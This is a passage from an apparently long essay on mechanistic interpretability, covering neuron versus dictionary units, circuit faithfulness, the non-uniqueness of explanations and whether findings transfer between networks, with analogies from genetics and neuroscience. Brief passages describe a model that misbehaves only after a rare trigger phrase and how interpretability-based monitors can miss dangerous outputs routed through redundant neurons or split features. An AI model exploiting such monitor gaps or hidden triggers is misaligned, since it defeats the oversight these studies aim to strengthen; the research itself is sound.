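These results show that training can favour modules, but not that it produces modules separate enough to study alone. A network can be more modular than 99.7 per cent of the networks it is compared with and still have parts that depend heavily on one another.

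### Bumps on the skull and mutations in a virus

Even when a system has parts, the first list of them may be useless. Around 1800 the physician Franz Joseph Gall divided the mind into 27 faculties, such as love of offspring, vanity and the urge to steal, and assigned each to its own organ in the brain. Gall thought that a large organ would push out the skull above it, so he tried to locate each faculty by feeling the heads of people with an extreme trait, such as pickpockets for the urge to steal.

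Counterexamples did little harm to phrenology, as the theory became known. If an honest man had a large organ of theft, phrenologists could say that an even larger organ of benevolence kept it in check. Experiments were harder to explain away. Gall had placed sexual desire in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. In the 1820s Pierre Flourens removed the cerebellum from pigeons and other animals, and found that they could no longer coordinate their movements. Gall was right that different regions of the brain do different things, but neuroscientists kept almost none of the organs on his list.

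Geneticists also had to revise their basic unit. Until the 1950s, many of them pictured genes as beads on a string. In this picture, a gene was the smallest thing that could affect a trait, the smallest that could mutate, and the smallest that two chromosomes could exchange. Seymour Benzer tested this using a virus that infects *E. coli*.

Benzer had mutant viruses that could grow in one strain of the bacterium but not in another. He let two mutants infect the first strain together and then put their offspring on the second, where only a virus with neither defect could grow. If the two defects were at different places in the DNA, an exchange between those places would occasionally produce a normal virus, and he could detect a single one among millions. He found that exchanges happened within a gene, and he mapped hundreds of sites in one small region of the virus's DNA. The sites lay in a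 line, like the genes that Sturtevant had mapped in flies.

Benzer used another test to find which sites belonged to the same functional unit. He infected the second strain with two mutants together, neither of which could grow there alone. They grew if their defects were in different functions, because each supplied what the other lacked, but usually didn't if their defects were in the same function. By this test, all those sites belonged to just two units.

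So the gene, pictured as a single bead, had combined three units. The unit of function was a long stretch of DNA, while mutation and exchange could involve single base pairs. Yet classical genetics was still correct for nearly everything people had used it for. Exchanges inside a gene are far too rare to affect Mendel's ratios in a few thousand peas, and Sturtevant's map was a less detailed version of the kind Benzer drew.

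The classical gene predicted numbers in crosses that nobody had yet made, and Benzer's finer units explained why those predictions worked. Gall took his faculties from everyday words for character, and phrenologists picked the cases that seemed to support them. The later map of the brain gives no reason to expect the faculties to be even roughly right. The interpretability researchers discussed below don't make this comparison, but it is a useful way to judge their units, which have also changed.

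### From neurons to features and partway back

A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between words, and layers called MLPs process the information at each word. The neurons, which are in the MLPs, were the first units that researchers tried to interpret.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) called the neuron the most natural unit of a network's computation but not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons responded to mixtures of unrelated things. The median neuron in the small model it studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and similar dictionaries.

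Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons did not test neurons fairly. An MLP layer combines the contributions of all its neurons into a shorter list of numbers before passing them on. The earlier comparisons used this list, in which each number mixes many neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the activations of the neurons themselves, the circuits they found were about 100 times smaller.

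Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about 459,000 neurons. The model had to choose the right form of a verb, such as "are" and not "is" after "The parents". To check a circuit, they held every neuron outside it at its average activation and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{score with the circuit} - \text{score with nothing}}{\text{score with the full model} - \text{score with nothing}}$$

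where the score is how strongly the model prefers the right verb, and "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. Suppose the preference is 5 points for the full model, 4.5 for the circuit and 0 for nothing. The faithfulness is then 0.9. They also checked the reverse, that averaging out the circuit while leaving everything else alone removed the preference. With an improved way of ranking neurons by their effect on the answer, about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, which was as good as the circuits made from autoencoder features.

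Arora and colleagues then repeated an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues had done with a dictionary on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. An automatic search found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Turning a group up or down changed the model's answer for five of the six groups, in ways that fitted their labels. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron was usually enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

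It is impressive that two different methods found such similar steps in two different models, but Arora and colleagues knew what Lindsey and colleagues had found, and they chose the 23 neurons by hand. The connections are also much less tidy than the neurons, and Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 of them to reach a faithfulness above 80 per cent in the verb task. They accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

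Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

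Benzer mapped the positions of mutations and also sorted them by what they did. The map showed hundreds of sites, but the sorting found only two units. Someone who sorts neurons only by what activates them could mistake one function for two.

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now thinks the essay misread its evidence. Its main example of superposition was a car feature that seemed to spread across dog neurons in InceptionV1. Cammarata says no later part of the network uses that combination, so the network wasn't storing the car feature there. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable. After Cammarata retrained the network with a better design but the same size and training data, at least 99 per cent were easy to interpret.

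Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of its neurons have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things developed in small steps. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

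The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and reasonable people could count that as one job or three. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the number as a rough guide.

### Too many neurons at once

Readable neurons are little help if a model uses too many of them at once. Tigges and colleagues tested how many a model from the same Qwen family needs at once. For each word, they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in most of the MLP neurons, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

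inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked how many neurons a model has to keep per token if its loss may rise by no more than that 2.9 per cent, and repeated the test on 23 open models. The share fell as models grew, but the number rose:

| Model | Share of neurons needed per token | Number needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 37.9% | 14,000 |
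| Largest Gemma 3 (27 billion weights) | 21.5% | 286,000 |

The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary models, though only by a factor of 1.4 in one of them. The test on Qwen had left out a group of neurons that are always in use. When inneratom-ai included them, the same rule kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent.

Two hundred neurons can be enough for Llama while a Gemma model needs 286,000 because the two tests measure different things. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make the difference between "is" and "are", with everything else held at its average. The other test counts everything the model needs to predict the next token about as well as usual, including its grammar, topic and style. A researcher with a narrow question may therefore be able to work with a short list, but a full account of even one prediction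 requires a very long list, which is longer still in larger models.

Arora and colleagues also left attention unexplained, because they treated it as fixed when they worked out which neurons mattered. Ameisen and colleagues had done the same for Haiku.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that the overlap researchers expected to find in neurons occurs in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. A model most needs to save space there, and overlap everywhere would create too much noise. If Linsefors is right, researchers may need neurons to describe some of a model's computation and a dictionary to describe what passes between layers.

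### Circles, curves and splitting features

Dictionaries also have a problem, because some of what a network represents isn't a direction. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The days are about 51 degrees apart, so if Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). The first number is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, so a later layer needs both numbers to tell the days apart. Changing a model's position on the circle also changed its answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

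A sparse autoencoder could give each day of the week its own entry and reproduce all seven points exactly. But a researcher who read the entries one at a time would not learn that the points form a circle, which is what explains how the model can count from one day to another.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found a more complicated case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model counts the characters in the current line to determine when to start a new one, and it represents the count as a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions. Individual features each cover a stretch of the curve, like the marks on a ruler. Each feature is easy to describe, but the useful part is the whole curve. Neurons could have the same problem, since a neuron that fires at around 40 characters would count as interpretable in the studies above even if it were only one piece of such a curve.

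Features also split as dictionaries grow. In Anthropic's 2023 study, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a dictionary eight times as large, that feature became three. One fired mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on strings that encoded ordinary text.

Splitting can leave a general feature that fails to fire on some of the cases it seems to cover. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues studied features for words that start with a particular letter. A feature for words starting with S might fire on most such words but not on "short". This happens because the training method rewards using few features at a time. The dictionary could represent "short" with two features, one for the word and one for its first letter, but it uses one fewer if the feature for "short" also carries the information about S and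 the general feature stays off. A monitor that relied on the general feature would then miss "short".

Splitting would matter less if it eventually stopped. Benzer's sites also multiplied as the map became more detailed, but the process ended at single base pairs, and the two functional units remained. In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues looked for such an end point in dictionaries. They trained a second dictionary on the entries of the first and found that many of those entries could be broken down further. An entry for Einstein, for example, was roughly a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So larger dictionaries don't seem to be approaching a list of smallest units.

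This is less of a problem for neurons, because a network has a fixed number of them and the researcher doesn't choose it. Neurons do become more specific in larger networks, but within any one network, their level of detail is a property of that network. Cammarata found that a small version of the image classifier might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger version might have several for different kinds of car.

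### Networks built to have separate parts

Interpretability researchers can also try to build a network whose parts are easier to separate. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes the main example, the sparsely connected models that Gao cites in defence of ambitious interpretability. Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step, which left only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model has few connections, so the network can't easily spread a computation over thousands of them.

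One of their tasks was to close a piece of text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Gao and colleagues tested such circuits by holding the rest of the network at its average values, as Arora and colleagues did. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

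A sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability. Making the weights sparser reduces ability further. Larger models offer a better trade-off, but the team could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and leading models have many thousands of times as many weights. For now, sparse networks are more useful for suggesting what to look for in ordinary networks than for replacing them.

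Most natural sciences have never been able to design a simpler version of what they study. Mendel could choose peas with clear-cut traits but couldn't design a simpler pea. Biology came closest in 2016, when a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow on its own in a laboratory. The team didn't know what 149 of those genes did, so reducing the number of genes wasn't enough to explain the cell. Gao's team has an advantage because it made the connections sparse, and a researcher has to trace the connections.

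### What would make a feature real

Even if somebody found a perfect dictionary of features, one could still object that features aren't natural units in the way cells are. A cell has a membrane, repairs damage and divides, so biologists didn't have to decide where one cell stopped and the next began. A feature has no membrane and doesn't repair or reproduce itself. Gradient descent changes the weights behind it whenever this lowers the error, and other features may depend on the same weights.

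CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, started from the idea that circuits compete to survive training much as organisms compete to survive, which might have answered this objection. But this idea assumes we can tell which weights belong to which circuit, and CarolusRenniusVitellius came to see that as the hard part. One suggestion is to look for things that training preserves or removes together.

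The objection is a good reason not to rely on the comparison with cells, but it doesn't show that networks have no parts. A pendulum clock's rod doesn't repair or copy itself either, but it is still the right part to examine if the clock runs slow in summer. Self-maintenance gave biologists evidence that the cell's boundary was not something they had imposed. Interpretability researchers have to get that kind of evidence in other ways.

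Researchers could check whether methods with different assumptions find the same part, when the people using one method don't know the results of the other. They could also check whether a finer description explains why a coarser one worked, as Benzer's did for the classical gene. For example, if a base64 feature splits into three, the three together should predict the effect of amplifying the original.

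Simon's definition suggests a more direct test. Let $E(A)$ be the effect on the output of changing part $A$, and $E(A,B)$ the effect of changing $A$ and $B$ together. Their interaction is

$$E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

If changing one part moves the output by 3 points and changing another moves it by 2, changing both would move it by 5 if the parts didn't interact. In that case, a researcher can study each part alone for this purpose. If changing both moves it by 9 instead, the interaction is 4 points, which studying the parts separately would miss. In a nearly decomposable network, most pairs of parts in different circuits would interact only weakly, and large interactions would mostly occur within a circuit.

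Simon warned that complex systems without this kind of structure may largely escape our observation and understanding, and the same could be true of whole regions of a network. Researchers should therefore pick some of the pairs at random, because the circuits they have already explained are probably the ones that separate most easily.

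## Whether full access to a network singles out one explanation

A network could divide neatly into parts and still leave researchers arguing about what those parts compute. They do at least have far better evidence to argue from than most scientists. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah listed six advantages of studying an artificial network instead of a brain:

- Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like. The recordings have no noise, and the neurons don't tire or change between experiments.
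- They know every connection, including how strong it is and whether it excites or inhibits.
- Image networks reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, so they have few distinct neurons. By Olah's count, the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000, while the first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million.
- They can start with random noise and adjust it until it strongly excites a neuron. A neuron that fires for photographs of dogs might be responding to an ear, or even to a watermark. If the adjusted noise turns into a whole dog's head, the neuron is probably detecting the whole head.
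- They can switch off any neuron, fix its activation or rewrite its connections.
- They can all study the same network. A neuroscientist can't send a colleague the neuron from last year's paper, but anyone can look up neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, which detects cars.

The last advantage helps with settling disputes, as when Cammarata went back to InceptionV1 to recheck the car feature described in *Zoom In*.

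Good access doesn't guarantee fast progress, though. *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, a 2021 forum post, points out how much neuroscientists have managed with much worse access. In 1953, with only crude electrodes and no map of the wiring, James Olds and Peter Milner found that an electric current through certain regions of a rat's brain acted as a reward. But their result didn't explain how the brain computes a reward, which is much harder to find out than where to put an electrode.

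### What nobody can learn from outside

Full access to a network removes a limit on what anyone can learn from its behaviour alone. The American mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956 that this limit exists for machines with a finite number of internal states.

A sealed box has a button and a lamp. The first press turns the lamp on, the second turns it off, and so on. The box may have two internal states, one for on and one for off. Or it may have four states in a ring, with the lamp on in the first and third and off in the second and fourth. No sequence of presses can distinguish these two boxes. A third box counts the presses and behaves like the others until the millionth, after which its lamp never lights again. Someone who stops after a million presses can't rule this box out, and for any longer test there is another box that counts higher. Moore concluded that no experiment of this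 kind can identify a completely unknown machine.

If we know the box has at most ten states, twenty presses are enough to predict the lamp for ever, because a box that small can't count to a million. But those presses still won't show whether it has two states or four.

A customer who can only chat with a language model is in much the same position. If the model misbehaves only after one rare phrase, it looks safe to anyone who never types that phrase. A researcher with the weights has what determines the model's behavior after every phrase, including that one, although the phrase may still be very hard to find.

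### Two readings of the same neurons

A similar problem arises when researchers try to describe the wiring in simpler terms. Even a network with two hidden neurons shows it. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one input is 1, a task called XOR. Neuron 1 adds the inputs. Neuron 2 adds them, subtracts 0.5 and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is three times neuron 1 minus four times neuron 2.

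| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

One researcher says that neuron 1 means "at least one input is on" and neuron 2 means "both are on", so the network computes "at least one, but not both". A second researcher swaps the labels, saying that neuron 1 means "both", because it reaches 2 only when both inputs are on, and neuron 2 means "at least one", because it rises above zero when either input is on. Both accounts fit every activation and every output in the table.

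An intervention can distinguish the two accounts. Suppose we give the network two zeros but set neuron 1 to 2, the value it has when both inputs are on. According to the first researcher, "at least one" is now true and "both" is false, so the output should be on. According to the second, "both" is true and "at least one" is false, so the output should be off. The output is 6, which is on if we count anything above 0.5 as on. There are twelve ways to give one neuron a value from a different row of the table. The first account predicts the result correctly in all twelve cases, and the second in none.

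Researchers call this an interchange intervention. It is central to causal abstraction, the most developed theory of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025).

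### Tens of thousands of explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can satisfy criteria like these, a property called identifiability in statistics. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR. The network is small enough to search thoroughly.

They first worked up from the wiring, trying every way of removing neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", so that each gate followed from the ones before it. The average circuit had about 536 readings, for a total of 45,543.

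They also started from the algorithm, writing out two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that matched each one's steps under every interchange intervention. Both algorithms had matches, 159 in total. The test that settled the dispute about the two-neuron network left all of these as candidates in a network with only four more hidden neurons.

When Méloux and colleagues widened both hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

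These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection. The readings also had to be logic gates, which can be a poor description of what a neuron does. In the two-neuron network, for example, neuron 1 counts how many inputs are on, and both researchers' labels leave out part of that count.

The number of explanations also fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. This may be because the network had fewer neurons to spare. A language model has to learn so much that it may have little room for alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results might not apply to language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why.

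### Spare parts in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers have found many cases where several circuits do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models continue a repeated sequence, such as writing D after "A B C D … A B C". They varied how common the tokens were and used an automatic method to extract 75 circuits. The circuits differed, even between repeated runs with equally common tokens.

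These differences mattered very little. For example, connections the method had selected only for rare tokens also helped with common ones. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 per cent of their performance. To check that they could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same method correctly found different circuits for the two rules.

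Other researchers have found differences that do matter. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven of an analyst's choices within reasonable limits, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore can't assume that two circuits for the same task provide the same explanation, and have to test each circuit in the conditions that produced the other.

The interpretability company Goodfire reported that a large model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but switched to "Simba" when researchers removed 18 neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) ran a similar experiment on three smaller models. For each question, such as who the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King* is, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with the ones they had for a simpler question, such as who the main character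 is. This usually changed the model's preferred answer to that of the simpler question, for example from "Scar" to "Simba".

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every subset. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, while the other two models required seven and eight. Across all the questions, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. Such alternatives seemed more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between higher and lower confidence after seeing some of the results.

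Some of this is redundancy, which is different from ambiguity. If a bridge has two cables and either could hold it up alone, there is no single answer to which one holds it up, and a good description would mention both. Similarly, an explanation that mentions only one of the two groups of neurons is incomplete, and adding the second may complete it.

The choice of intervention can also affect the explanation. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to help a model choose the capital of a country. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, but giving them the values they had for other countries made almost no difference. The model's preference depended on these neurons having roughly their usual values, but there was no sign that they carried information about the country. Someone who had only set them to zero could easily have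 called them capital-city neurons.

### Stricter criteria and their cost

One response is to demand more of an explanation. Causal abstraction looks demanding, but an explanation can meet its standard even when the translation between the network and the algorithm does the computation instead of the network. If a network's activations are different for every input, a powerful enough translation could recover the input from them and then carry out any algorithm itself. Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on the translation and under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm. They then perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out which person in a sentence receives something, even though the models couldn't do this task at all.

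Most researchers avoid the loophole by allowing only linear translations, which are built from weighted sums. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be. They did find that simpler translations were enough later in training, so researchers would be sensible to report how complicated a translation they needed and compare it with the one they needed for a random network.

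Other proposals address different weaknesses. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a very different circuit, and aims to guarantee that circuits stay stable. *Position* (2026) asks researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, researchers who copy an activation from one input to another usually assume that this doesn't trigger a pathway the network would not normally use. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) criticizes causal abstraction for being all or nothing, which makes it hard to say that one imperfect explanation is better than another.

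Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every network contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, and that an explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations layer by layer. By this standard, "neuron 1 counts the inputs that are on" would be a more faithful explanation of the two-neuron network than either of the researchers' labels. But the closest match to the activations is the network's own arithmetic, the long description that researchers were trying to simplify. Any shorter description leaves something out, and two people may reasonably leave out different things.

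For this reason, some researchers would accept several explanations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a view on which researchers can use a sparse autoencoder's features to predict and control a model without claiming that the features are the model's real concepts. Méloux and colleagues mention that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Physicists can easily accept both because they can translate one into the other. It is harder to accept two explanations of a model if one implies that a safeguard will work and the other implies that it won't.

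### Equations for a nerve impulse

The nerve impulse is a good historical test of how much precise measurement can settle. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that described the impulse very accurately, although nobody knew what structures in the nerve produced it. The interpretability researchers above do not compare this case with neural networks.

An impulse is a brief change in the voltage across a nerve fibre's membrane. It is hard to study because the voltage affects how easily charged atoms, or ions, cross the membrane, and the ions change the voltage as they cross. Hodgkin and Huxley broke this loop with the voltage clamp, an electronic circuit that holds the voltage steady by supplying exactly as much current as the ions carry. The supplied current therefore measures the flow of ions.

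Hodgkin and Huxley used the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which is wide enough to hold an electrode. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini, 2025) describes how they separated the currents. When the voltage jumped, current flowed into the fibre and then out of it. They replaced the sodium outside the fibre with choline, which can't cross the membrane, and the inward current disappeared. What remained was the potassium current, and subtracting it from the total gave the sodium current.

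Their equation for the voltage $V$ is

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - \bar{g}_{\text{Na}}\,m^3h\,(V - E_{\text{Na}}) - \bar{g}_{\text{K}}\,n^4\,(V - E_{\text{K}}) - \bar{g}_{\text{L}}\,(V - E_{\text{L}})$$

The voltage changes at a rate that depends on the external current, $I$, minus the currents carried by sodium, potassium and a small leak. $C$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge. Each $\bar{g}$ is how easily that kind of ion can cross when its path is fully open, and each $E$ is the voltage at which its flow stops. $m$, $h$ and $n$ lie between 0 and 1, change with voltage and time, and set how much of each path is open.

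The powers come from a guess by Hodgkin and Huxley that potassium could cross the membrane at a given place only when four charged particles there had all moved into position. If each is in position with probability $n$, all four are with probability $n^4$. When $n$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, $n^4$ goes from 0.0001 to 0.06 and then to 0.66, which reproduces the slow start they had seen in the potassium current. For sodium, they imagined three such particles and a fourth that could block the path.

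They fitted these numbers to measurements at fixed voltages, then used the equations to calculate what would happen when the voltage was free to change. The calculated impulse had the right shape and threshold, and travelled at 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 in the real fibre.

Hodgkin and Huxley did not think this proved their guess. They wrote that very different equations could probably have fitted the measurements just as well, and that the success of theirs was no evidence for the particles they had imagined. A fifth or sixth power would have fitted the potassium current slightly better than a fourth, but they didn't think the improvement was worth the extra complication. They also did not know how the ions crossed the membrane. According to Catacuzzeno and colleagues, Hodgkin and Huxley never mentioned ion channels in their papers and could not rule out that sodium crossed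 attached to a carrier molecule.

Other kinds of experiment decided between carriers and channels, which better fits to the same currents could not have done. Clay Armstrong put a molecule with a long, oily tail inside the fibre. The potassium current started normally and then died away, as if the molecule had entered an open pore and plugged it. Adding potassium outside cleared the block faster, as if the incoming ions had pushed the plug out. This is hard to explain with carriers. In the 1970s, researchers also detected the current that Hodgkin and Huxley had expected from moving charged particles but had failed to find. It was about 2 per cent of the peak sodium current.

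Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded the current through single channels in 1976, and Roderick MacKinnon's team worked out the structure of a potassium channel in 1998. Potassium channels have four subunits, which fits the fourth power in Hodgkin and Huxley's equation for potassium conductance. Some people still think one account of the impulse is not enough. *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* argues that the electrical approach and an incompatible rival have advanced understanding together.

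Hodgkin and Huxley could leave the question of mechanism to later researchers with better instruments. Interpretability researchers don't have that option, because they can already observe every weight and activation in a network. If two explanations fit all of these, no further measurement of the network will favour one over the other.

### Which questions access settles

Researchers with full access to a model can answer any question that a feasible calculation would settle, such as what the model does with a particular input or how its answer changes when they change a particular neuron. If two explanations predict different results for such a test, running it will show which one is wrong. If they predict the same results for every possible input and intervention, choosing between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

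In the difficult cases between these two, explanations may agree about everything researchers have tried but disagree about something they haven't. Suppose a developer builds a monitor around one group of neurons that can produce a dangerous answer, but a second group can produce the same answer without the first. The monitor may pass every test and then miss the answer when the model uses the second group.

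The developer could look for the second group before relying on the monitor. Yavuz could check all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons. The circuit that Arora and colleagues found for choosing between "is" and "are" has about 200 neurons, which gives about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ subsets. Full access makes the test of each subset exact, but no one will ever test more than a tiny fraction of them.

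## Whether findings in one network hold for the next

Working out a circuit can take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The work is far more useful if its results also hold for the replacement. Molecular biologists learned how genes work from a few bacteria and viruses, and they were lucky that much of what they learned was also true of people.

### From bacteria to elephants

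In the early 1940s, biologists who studied the viruses of bacteria each tended to work on a virus of their own choosing, which made their results hard to compare. In 1944 Max Delbrück persuaded many of them to concentrate on seven, called T1 to T7, that all infect the same strain of *E. coli*. Hershey and Chase used T2 in their blender experiment, and Benzer used T4 to map the inside of a gene.

Few people cared about these viruses for their own sake. Jacques Monod liked to say that what is true of *E. coli* is also true of elephants, and for the genetic code this was nearly right. In 1967 Marshall Nirenberg's laboratory compared the code in bacteria, toads and guinea pigs and found it essentially the same. In 1978 researchers gave *E. coli* artificial genes for human insulin, and the bacteria made the right protein chains. This worked only because bacteria and people read DNA in the same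 way. There are a few exceptions, such as human mitochondria, which read one of the usual stop signals as an amino acid.

Other findings didn't carry over. Elephants, for example, don't have the lac operon. Bacterial genes are nearly always unbroken stretches of DNA, and biologists had assumed that animal genes were too. In 1977 they discovered that animal genes often come in pieces, and that the cell cuts out the stretches in between before it makes a protein.

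Biologists can swap parts between species to test directly whether findings in one hold for another. In 2015 Aashiq Kachroo and colleagues replaced each of 414 genes that yeast can't live without with its human counterpart. Yeast and people last shared an ancestor about a billion years ago, but 47 per cent of the replacements worked. The process a gene belonged to predicted success better than the similarity between the two versions did. Human genes for making sterols, a kind of fat, tended to work in yeast, while those for starting DNA replication tended not to.

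### A drug that seemed to help mice

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) kills the nerve cells that control movement. Researchers study it in mice that carry a faulty human gene, SOD1, which causes about 2 per cent of human cases. In 2002 several laboratories reported that the antibiotic minocycline helped these mice live longer. But in a trial of 412 patients, published in 2007, those on minocycline got worse 25 per cent faster than those on a placebo, losing 1.30 points a month on a 48-point scale of everyday abilities, compared with 1.04.

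One explanation is that mice differ from people, or that a rare inherited form of the disease is a poor guide to other forms. Another, simpler explanation is that the finding was never true even of mice. In 2008 Sean Scott and colleagues reported tests of more than 70 drugs, including minocycline, on 18,000 of these mice, and none of the drugs clearly extended survival. The earlier successes were probably chance results from small groups of animals.

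Interpretability researchers should check for the same problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task still worked on another version in the same network. The versions differed in details such as how many people a sentence mentioned. Both circuits worked on each other's version in only 43 of 136 pairs. A circuit that fails when somebody rewords the task is unlikely to hold in a different network.

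### What networks have in common

The evidence that different networks share machinery is strongest for early vision. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah described finding the same early features, and even the same circuits, in image networks with different designs and training data. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi swapped parts between networks, much as Kachroo did with yeast. They used a simple learned adapter to join the first layers of one image network to the last layers of another. The combined networks still worked well, especially when the join was at an early layer.

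Language models share some attention patterns. An attention layer contains many units called heads, and researchers have found one kind, the induction head, in models of many sizes. An induction head finds an earlier appearance of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it will come next. If a text mentions "Katherine Maxwell" and later "Katherine", the head makes "Maxwell" more likely. By contrast, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that only 1 to 5 per cent of individual neurons recur across copies of GPT-2 with different random starting weights, though some matches may be hidden because a neuron can have several meanings.

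*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) made a much broader claim, that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A comparison of 78 image networks found that the more capable ones represented pictures more similarly to one another. Better language models also agreed more closely with image networks, although the language models were trained only on text and the image networks mostly on pictures. The paper suggests three reasons for convergence: fewer solutions work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and training favours simple solutions.

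"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares language models with image networks using 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, the researchers listed the 10 others that an image network placed nearest, did the same for the captions in a language model, and counted how many appeared in both lists. The highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10. The paper leaves open whether that is a lot. Chance alone would give about 0.1 shared neighbours out of 10, so the agreement is real but far from complete.

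### Similar by one measure and different by another

Whether networks are converging depends on what "similar" means. Suppose two networks each arrange six things along a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus | Apple | Pear |
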